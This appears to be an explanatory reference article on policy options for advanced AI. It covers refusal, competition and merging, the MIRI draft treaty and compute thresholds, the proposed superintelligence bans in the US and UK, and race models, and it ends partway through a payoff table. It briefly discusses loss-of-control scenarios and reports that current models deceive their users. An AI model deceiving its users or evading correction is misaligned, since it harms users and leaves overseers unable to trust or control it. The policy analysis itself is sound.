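# Policy options for advanced AI: forgoing it, permitting competitive use, and merging human and machine intelligence

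## What choices does a society have about advanced AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do with their minds, such as writing, calculating, planning and programming. Policy on advanced AI concerns the point at which such software does most of that work at least as well as skilled people. A society that expects to reach that point can decline to build the software, let companies, states and private users build and run it in competition with one another, or try to join human minds to it so that people become more capable as the software does. Writers proposed all three options, and many others, long before anyone could build such software.

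Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Many researchers call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) uses that term for systems that perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including ones new to them. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The boundary between the two is blurry, and most writers on superintelligence never define intelligence exactly. Machines could also outdo people without being superintelligent. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a system as clever as a person but twice as fast would win at any intellectual task with a time limit, and that software can copy itself.

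Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe two ways this could happen. People could gradually hand over more decisions until replacing the machines becomes too difficult, or the machines could suddenly become far more numerous or far more intelligent. Neither requires malice, since a powerful system that is indifferent to people could do them great harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity could in effect lose control over its future during 2027.

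Binding policy means rules backed by a law or treaty and enforced with penalties. For example, a statute that fines a company for failing to test its models before release is binding policy, while a company's promise to run those tests is a voluntary commitment that it can drop.

### What AI can do in December 2026

AI now completes long skilled tasks unaided, at least where someone can check the answer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled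 people who tried them. They do worse on work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A horizon of 27 hours means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people with the relevant expertise 27 hours. It does not mean that the model runs for 27 hours, or that it can do anything a person does in that time. METR measures the horizon by recording how long people take to complete a set of tasks and then having models attempt the same tasks. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the method,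 reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for the best models and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. The task set has changed since then, so 110 minutes and 27 hours are only roughly comparable.

METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double appears more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. Timing people on very long tasks is slow and expensive, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the calculation with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either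 direction. The analyst could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

Ordinary work seems harder for AI than the test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports internal estimates that agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure was 35%. These results suggest a time horizon of roughly two to four hours, perhaps a tenth of METR's best figure, though the tasks and models differ. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch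 AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

The AI of December 2026 is not yet fully advanced AI, although it often already qualifies in programming. A society deciding what to do about advanced AI is still deciding before it fully arrives, though perhaps not long before.

### De Garis's three camps

The division into refusing, building and merging comes most directly from Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who in 2008 was directing a project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China. In *The Artilect War*, he called godlike machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and predicted that the question of whether to build them would dominate world politics this century.

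De Garis's artilects go far beyond ordinary definitions of superintelligence. He estimated that the human brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits per second (10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ connections each × 10 signals a second). A hand-held machine that stored one bit on every atom and switched each atom in a quadrillionth of a second would process about 10⁴⁰ bits per second, or 10²⁴ times as many. He expected single-atom storage by about 2020, but no such machine existed by then. The number of bit flips is also a poor measure of intelligence. De Garis himself noted that the supercomputers of his day came close to the brain's rate but were nowhere near intelligent. The camps he described do not depend on this arithmetic, however.

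The Terrans, whom he named after the Latin word for the earth, oppose building artilects. They mainly fear that machines so far superior to people would come to see humans as pests and wipe them out. The Cosmists want to build artilects. They treat the project almost as a religion and see humanity as a stepping stone to a higher form of being. The Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by gradually adding components to their own brains.

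De Garis wrote of "two (arguably three)" groups, because a Terran would see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect and would treat both as the enemy. He thought some Cyborgs would hope the quarrel would disappear once everyone had become an artilect. After his talks he usually asked the audience to vote yes or no on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination, with no separate option for the Cyborg position. The results ranged from 60/40 in favor to 60/40 against.

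He expected the dispute to end in a war that would kill billions late in the century. He got that figure by extrapolating from the deaths in the Napoleonic wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three wars are weak evidence for such a forecast, and it has held up less well than his classification.

The camps are defined by beliefs about what ought to exist, whereas a government has to decide who may build what. The Terran belief translates readily into a policy of forgoing advanced AI, and campaigners have since drafted bans. The Cyborg belief becomes a policy of merging. The Cosmist belief corresponds less closely to a policy, because a minister who lets firms race to build advanced AI may have no interest in godlike machines and only want cheaper medicine or a stronger army. De Garis recognized this. Besides the Cosmists' religious longing,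 he listed economic momentum and military momentum, with rival defense ministries each unable to let the other get ahead. Those pressures lead to competitive use, in which many firms, states and people build and use advanced AI in rivalry under ordinary law, whether or not any of them are Cosmists.

### Sotala and Yampolskiy's five responses

Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, assumed that somebody would probably build AGI within twenty to one hundred years and that it might cause a catastrophe, so they set out to collect every proposal for dealing with it. Sotala announced the 2013 version of their paper in a blog post, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, describing it as the first comprehensive survey of the field, with 82 pages and over 250 references.

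They sorted the proposals into actions by society, external constraints on an AI system, and designs that make a system safe from within. The five responses they listed under actions by society only partly match de Garis's camps.

| Response | Proposals that Sotala and Yampolskiy include | Nearest camp in de Garis |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Leaving the matter alone because AGI is remote, because it is harmless, because early work would achieve little, or because human extinction would not matter | Cosmists, for the last reason only |
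| Integrating AI with society | Property law and trade that make peace worthwhile for people and machines; taxes to support people whom machines outcompete; better values in society for machines to absorb | None |
| Regulating research | Review boards for risky projects; public money for safety research; a treaty obliging states to regulate or suspend research once experts agree that there is reason for concern | None |
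| Enhancing humans | Devices that connect brains to computers; transferring human minds to computers | Cyborgs |
| Relinquishing the technology | Outlawing AGI, for good or until solutions exist; limits on powerful computer hardware | Terrans |

De Garis's account has no counterpart to regulation or integration. The people in it either want artilects to exist or want them not to, and none of them proposes licensing their development. It also leaves out constraints on the machines themselves, which take up much of the survey, such as sealing a system off from the outside world, having several systems keep one another in check, or building one that only answers questions. This is partly because he expected engineers to make artilects through an artificial version of evolution, whose products would be too complex to predict. If Terrans believed that engineers could reliably constrain an artilect,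 they would have less reason to fear one, and the camps might look different. His camps also exclude each other, while Sotala and Yampolskiy say that the best course may combine several proposals. For example, a country could fund safety research, license developers and support work on brain implants at the same time.

Because the survey is about how to respond to a danger, it says little about why anyone would want advanced AI, beyond profit and military advantage. The wish to see greater minds exist appears only as a form of doing nothing, where Sotala and Yampolskiy cite de Garis for the thought that, among hundreds of billions of stars, the survival of one planet's inhabitants is irrelevant. That category fits the Cosmists poorly, since they would devote their lives to building such minds.

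Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey has no heading for competition either. They discuss arms races between states and between companies as a danger and an obstacle to regulation, but never as a course that a government might choose. A government that chose competition and relied on ordinary property and contract law to keep order would fall between their categories of doing nothing and integrating AI with society. They also write little about politics. De Garis asked who would hold each position and what they would do to those who disagreed, but Sotala and Yampolskiy give one sentence to the war he predicted. Each classification has headings that the other lacks, so forgoing, competition and merging cannot be the whole list, and some options appear in neither classification.

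### Delaying the technology and delaying the rules

Whichever option a society prefers, someone will suggest waiting until people learn more. That could mean that developers stop or slow down, or that lawmakers hold off on making rules while developers carry on.

Suppose a parliament is considering two bills, and the sponsors of both say that nobody understands advanced AI well enough yet. The halt bill forbids companies to train any model more capable than today's for three years. The study bill appoints a commission to report in three years and puts no duties on companies before then. Both bills allow three years for study, but the halt bill limits researchers to models like today's, while the study bill lets them observe each new generation as it arrives. There may be many generations. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double ten times in three years,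 roughly a thousandfold increase, if the trend lasted that long, which nobody can promise.

Real proposals also divide between delaying the technology and delaying the rules. thezvi reports that Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), has called for a pause on the technology until alignment and security are in a much better state. Sotala and Yampolskiy record an earlier suggestion by the American judge Richard Posner that dedicated efforts against the risk could wait while people gathered more information. That is closer to delaying the rules, although Posner also proposed a federal board with the power to forbid dangerous research. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey lists his advice to wait under doing nothing, and a ban lasting until solutions exist under relinquishing the technology.

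"We do not understand this yet" can therefore serve as an argument for either bill, and a member of parliament who accepts it still has to decide whether developers or lawmakers should wait. Voting for both bills would make little sense, because the halt bill is a binding rule of the kind the study bill would postpone. A halt would avoid this conflict only if it required no law. The leading companies could agree among themselves to slow down or stop, a possibility thezvi mentions alongside government action, and lawmakers could then decide later.

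## What would forgoing advanced AI require?

A society could forgo advanced AI permanently or until stated conditions are met. Several AI companies have said they would halt if their systems became too difficult to operate safely. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders's office objected that none of them had taken meaningful steps to back up those statements, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. A company that stops alone also risks losing customers to competitors that continue. The detailed proposals therefore rely on law, but they differ on what it should forbid.

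### What the proposals forbid

The widest ban would cover all large-scale training. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, by running huge amounts of text and other data through it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, drafted a treaty for such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop training above a fixed size, whatever the developer's purpose. They chose size because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. They expect the halt might have to last decades.

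The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls only for a ban on superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people signed. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* lists among them Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The demand is one sentence long, which probably made it easier for people who agree on little else to sign. It leaves open who would judge the scientific consensus and how public support would be measured.

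Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would forbid AI systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his *Keep the Future Human*, argues that this combination makes AI uncontrollable. He would allow systems with only one of the properties, such as a program that just bids in auctions (autonomous), a small, weak language model (general), or AlphaGo (capable), which beat the best human players of the board game Go. He would also allow systems with two of the properties, under much closer supervision.

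Aguirre calls what remains "Tool AI" and thinks it could deliver almost everything people want from the technology, although cures for diseases would take longer. People would make the important decisions. Where a tool acted on its own, its makers would have to state the probability of failure and justify the figure, as engineers do for other safety-critical machines. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs about software, which now work for short programs and simple properties, will eventually cover properties such as "a person can shut this system down".

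Aguirre wrote that people were still closely involved in what most AI systems did. That is less true at the end of 2026, now that models carry out long tasks on their own. They are already general, and companies are making them both more autonomous and more capable, so products on sale are now close to Aguirre's line. Enforcing that line would probably mean reducing the autonomy of some existing agents as well as forbidding new ones.

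A government could also restrict the data centers that AI runs on. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would halt construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centers, so the bill would slow their growth without banning any model.

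### The draft treaty, step by step

Scher and colleagues' treaty would start with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council and bring in as many other countries as they could. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The council would start small so that it could change the rules quickly, because most of the treaty's numbers would need revision as the technology changed.

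The treaty limits training runs by the number of operations they use, meaning single additions or multiplications. It forbids runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and requires neither for smaller runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so developers could not have trained either one under the treaty. People could keep using models that already existed.

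To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

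The cap on chips fits the limits on training reasonably well. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about half of that. Sixteen of them would therefore do about 8 × 10¹⁵ a second, reaching 10²² operations in two weeks but taking about four years to reach 10²⁴. A secret laboratory that obeyed the cap on chips could break the rule on approval, but it would struggle to break the outright ban.

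Inside monitored buildings, inspectors would check whether chips were training new models or running existing ones (inference). At first, they would need to be on site with physical access to the machines. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips so that owners could use the chips more freely with fewer visits. These mechanisms are at an early stage, and Scher and colleagues think owners could probably get around them if nobody knew where the chips were.

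The treaty also restricts research, a step its drafters call controversial and normally a bad idea. If researchers kept finding better ways to train models, developers could make more dangerous systems without using more computation. The ban would cover research that leads toward superintelligence or would undermine the inspections, but not narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

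The coalition would answer violations with diplomatic pressure, sanctions and controls on chip exports. If those failed, members could act to disrupt the project. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher listed destroying infrastructure as a possible measure. The treaty would leave most chips in place, so a country that withdrew might be able to train a dangerous system before others could react. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give the others perhaps a decade's warning. The drafters chose the weaker arrangement because it keeps useful AI running and governments are more likely to accept it.

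Lifting the halt would require, among other things, strong controls on misuse and a field of alignment research with years of demonstrated success. A single development project under global monitoring might then proceed. The proposal leaves the exact conditions open, and governments could add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. The halt would therefore have a purpose but no end date, and an impatient member could argue that the conditions were already met.

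A system for tracking chips and interviewing scientists could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that superintelligence would be worse, since between one and ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. They also suggest safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and shared control between countries. Their comparison is persuasive only to someone who already thinks superintelligence could arrive fairly soon, because anyone who thinks it is remote would be accepting surveillance now to prevent something that may not happen.

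The treaty is also a year old. Its drafters thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025, but warned that delay would weaken it. They wrote that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. OpenAI's agents already complete some of its research tasks unaided. That may not yet be a substantial part, but a treaty negotiated now would probably need rules on how companies use their existing models, and these rules would be more intrusive than controls on training.

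### The bills in London and Washington

Bills to ban superintelligence are before two legislatures. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British one on September 8, 2026, with support from several parties. It would ban developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to champion an international ban. Miotti calls it the first such bill in the world, but he is not neutral, because he founded and runs ControlAI, the nonprofit behind it. The Jakarta Post reported that more than 70 members of both houses have urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. A bill from an individual MP seldom becomes law unless the government gives it parliamentary time, so Burnham's support matters more than theirs.

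The American bill is much more detailed. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and started reviewing models. The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, developers would have to submit plans before building a system and obtain approval before releasing it.

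Under the bill, a person who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that forces it to dissolve. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban, but the domestic ban would take effect without one.

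Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, changed their definition of superintelligence in September. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. By the time they introduced the bill, they defined it as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate. Both definitions also include any system capable of disempowering humanity.

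The earlier wording would have permanently banned much of what people mean by advanced AI, and perhaps some models already on sale. The later wording would exclude a system that only equals people, although the pause could still cover it. Both set a lower bar than the usual definition of superintelligence. How much either wording covered would depend heavily on which humans a court used for the comparison, since a model can beat the average adult in most subjects long before it beats the leading expert in each.

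As of November 2026, the bill was in committee in the Senate (S. 5493) and the House (H.R. 10538). Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, but the new Congress doesn't meet until January, when unfinished bills lapse and sponsors must reintroduce them. Trump could also veto it. He told the United Nations in September that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, although he seemed to be using the word as a new name for AI in general.

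### How a compute threshold works and why it wears away

The treaty and the American bill both use a compute threshold, an amount of computation in training above which a rule applies. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, which makes it attractive to lawmakers. The usual approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model does about two operations per parameter to process each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

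Suppose a company plans a model with 100 billion parameters and has 15 trillion tokens of text. Training would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the American bill's threshold of 10²⁵, so the pause would not apply. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the pause would apply, although the two models would probably perform almost identically. Under the treaty, the company could train neither model, since even the smaller run is nine times the limit.

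The calculation is more complicated for models that use only some of their parameters at a time, because only the parameters used for each token count. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. With the 14.8 trillion tokens in its main training run, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to Scher and colleagues' estimate of 4 × 10²⁴. Counting all its parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ and put the model on the wrong side of the American threshold.

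A bigger difficulty is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls each year to a third of the previous year's figure. If that trend continued, a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations would allow more capable systems each year, as follows.

| Years after the law passes | Operations needed to match a model that first took 10²⁵ | Computation that a run of 10²⁵ would have needed at the start to do as well |
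|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²² | 7.3 × 10²⁷ |

After three years, a company that stayed just under the legal limit could build a model as good as one that would have taken 27 times that limit when the law passed. After six years, someone using only the 16 chips that the treaty lets anyone own without monitoring could train a model as good as the original 10²⁵ model in about three weeks.

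Actual progress is less regular than the table shows. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Some improvements may work only in very large training runs and be of little use to someone with 16 chips. The table also leaves out what a company does with a model after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it has more time to reason, and a threshold for training does not count the computation used for that reasoning.

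Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold over time. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, another Senate bill, defines advanced AI as a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but lets the responsible secretary propose a new definition. That bill would set up a testing program, not a halt, but a law imposing a halt could include the same provision. Cutting the threshold to a third of its previous level each year would hold capability roughly constant for a while. But the rule would eventually cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to do so, which is their main reason for restricting research.

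Sanders and Casar add a test of what a system can do. Their bill would ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Better algorithms would not make this test less effective, but it is hard to apply. Scher and colleagues point out that current models already lie to their users despite their developers' efforts. A literal ban on the ability to deceive would therefore cover many models now in use, while a looser reading would leave the department to decide how much deception to allow.

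### Three earlier attempts at restraint

Scientists and governments have held back from dangerous or objectionable technologies before, with mixed results.

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to replace the halt with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

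The moratorium on recombinant DNA held partly because it restricted so little. It covered a few kinds of experiment for less than a year, in a small field whose members mostly knew one another and depended on public grants. Hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. The moratorium is a good precedent for a short pause while experts write rules, but a much weaker one for a halt of several decades in an industry that invests hundreds of billions of dollars.

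Restraint over human cloning has lasted longer. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned cloning people. The UN General Assembly condemned it in a nonbinding declaration in 2005, and the United States still has no federal law against it. Even so, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Technical difficulty only partly explains this, since Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018.

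There was never much demand for human cloning, however. Most of the public finds the idea repugnant, the procedure would endanger mother and child, and infertile couples have better options. Even a law that nearly everyone supports may not stop a determined individual. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, although the scientific community widely opposed it, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. His experiment caused a scandal but did not endanger the world, whereas a single violation of a ban on superintelligence might.

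Cloning is nevertheless the closest parallel to a ban on superintelligence alone, because most governments forbade reproductive cloning but let much of the related research continue. That research moved steadily closer to what the law forbade, and by 2013 researchers in Oregon had cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells. A superintelligence ban that allowed all other AI research would have the same problem, and more people would want to build superintelligence than want to clone a person.

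Countries can secretly break a ban that has no inspectors, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The United States gave up its offensive program in 1969, partly because its leaders thought biological weapons were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the treaty, then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

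Most countries have nevertheless kept to the convention, as far as anyone knows, and it probably helped to make the weapons disreputable. The Soviet case is still directly relevant to AI, because a powerful government thought the technology was worth having, could hide it, and cheated on an enormous scale. Large AI training runs are easier to detect than cultures of bacteria, because they need thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. But the rewards of AI are also far larger than those of germ warfare or cloning were, and how far rival states would trust each other to give them up is a separate question.

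### Can a law define superintelligence?

Landes notes that the American bill needs a definition that would survive constitutional scrutiny. Under American law, a criminal statute must give fair notice of what it forbids, and a researcher facing 20 years in prison could reasonably ask what "exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains" means. People disagree about how to count domains. Models' abilities are also very uneven, so one may prove difficult theorems and still fail at an office assistant's everyday work.

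A law can avoid most of this trouble by forbidding something easier to measure. A developer can calculate how many operations a training run will take, and an inspector can count chips. The treaty forbids runs above 10²⁴ operations whether or not the result would be superintelligent, so no court would need to decide whether it was. The serious drawback is that the rule would also stop many harmless models. Legislators accept a similar drawback when they set speed limits, which apply to careful drivers too.

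Lawmakers can also write a general standard and leave the details to an expert agency, as they do for medicines. Congress didn't have to define "safe" precisely for every drug before regulators could demand trials. The American bill partly follows this model, since the new department would write the rules and review each advanced system. Prosecutors would still have to prove in court that a particular system was superintelligent before anyone went to prison for building it. The offense would be clearer if the law defined it as training a large model without approval.

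Timing is a more serious problem for a ban on superintelligence alone. A regulator can test a system's abilities only after someone has trained it, and by then the system might be impossible to control. Any such ban needs a second rule that applies earlier, such as a compute threshold, a list of warning signs or a duty to submit plans in advance. The American bill contains all three, but the 2025 Statement contains none, which is acceptable only because it is a public appeal and not a law.

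### Would a ban drive the work underground?

Some critics expect a ban to push research into secret laboratories, where nobody would check it for safety. This concern has some merit, because companies now publish test results and let outside groups examine their models, and a hidden project would do neither. It would also tend to attract people who worry less about the danger or the law.

Frontier AI training is hard to hide. It takes thousands of expensive chips from a handful of manufacturers, a large supply of electricity, and people with rare skills, whose colleagues would notice if they disappeared from public work. A project might continue in secret despite a ban, but it would lose easy access to investors, customers and new staff, and would probably move much more slowly than the open industry does now. A ban that did not stop everyone would still be worthwhile if the benefit of delaying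 dangerous systems outweighed the danger added by secrecy.

That reply is weaker when applied to governments, which can hide buildings, pay for them without investors and order people to keep quiet. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025 but might appear as governments realized what superintelligence could do for them. They name covert state projects as one of the main ways the treaty could fail. If algorithms kept improving, such projects would fit in smaller buildings each year and be harder for inspectors to detect.

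## Could rival states keep to a halt?

The usual objection to a halt is that every government would want to cheat, because a state that carried on while its rivals stopped could overtake them in science, trade and war. That would make inspectors' work harder. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, raised this objection to the Statement on Superintelligence, noting that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the institute's warning and tries to answer it.

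Game theorists call the situation in the objection a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had. Whether rival AI powers are in a prisoner's dilemma depends mostly on how bad an AI disaster would be compared with losing the race.

### Why racing teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

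A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a ceiling, μ. The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with recklessness.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of all cases when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Two bitter enemies (e = 1) with μ = 1 would both accept a 50% risk of disaster.

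Armstrong and his coauthors then let the teams know more, and the risk went up. The table applies their formulas to four cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (μ) | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
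| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. For example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy has to lower its safety to 0.3, because otherwise the runner-up could win by dropping all its precautions. Ignorance is always safest in this model. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little, as in the last row.

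This result is a problem for a treaty with inspections. Inspectors would tell each side much about the other's chips and laboratories, and if the treaty collapsed, both would start racing with that knowledge. But the teams in the model can't stop competing, however careful they are, so the model can't be used to judge whether the same information might have persuaded them not to race at all. In the model, a disaster is also never worse than losing to one's worst enemy, though most people would probably consider human extinction much worse.

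### When a pause is in both states' interest

Roussel and colleagues change both of those features. In their model, two states can each race or pause, and a disaster can be much worse than defeat. Most of the authors are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, but two, including Anthony Aguirre, also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement.

Four quantities determine what each state should do, three of which are defined here. The capability gap, Δ, is how far the stronger state (the frontrunner) is ahead of the weaker one (the laggard). The winner's advantage, W, is how much better it is to win than to lose when nothing goes wrong. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing, while at lower values it shares in benefits such as new medicines. C is the harm that uncontrolled superintelligence does to each state,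 whichever one built it. If C is 2, a disaster is worth −2 to each state, compared with 1 for a safe win.

The last quantity, σ, stands for technological uncertainty and in practice measures how much luck affects who wins. When σ is near zero, the state with the higher score is almost certain to win, and as it grows, the race becomes closer to a coin toss. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always builds it.

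They assume that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and that a winner that paused has none. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question. An older survey put the combined chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These figures make 15% a reasonable guess, but the researchers were judging AI in general, not a race between two governments.

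As a simplified case, suppose the two states are equal, W is 1, and a state that races alone is certain to win. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone still runs the 15% risk, so its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C.

| Choices | Payoff to a state | If C = 1 | If C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.7 | 0.1 |
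| It pauses and its rival races | −0.15C | −0.15 | −0.75 |
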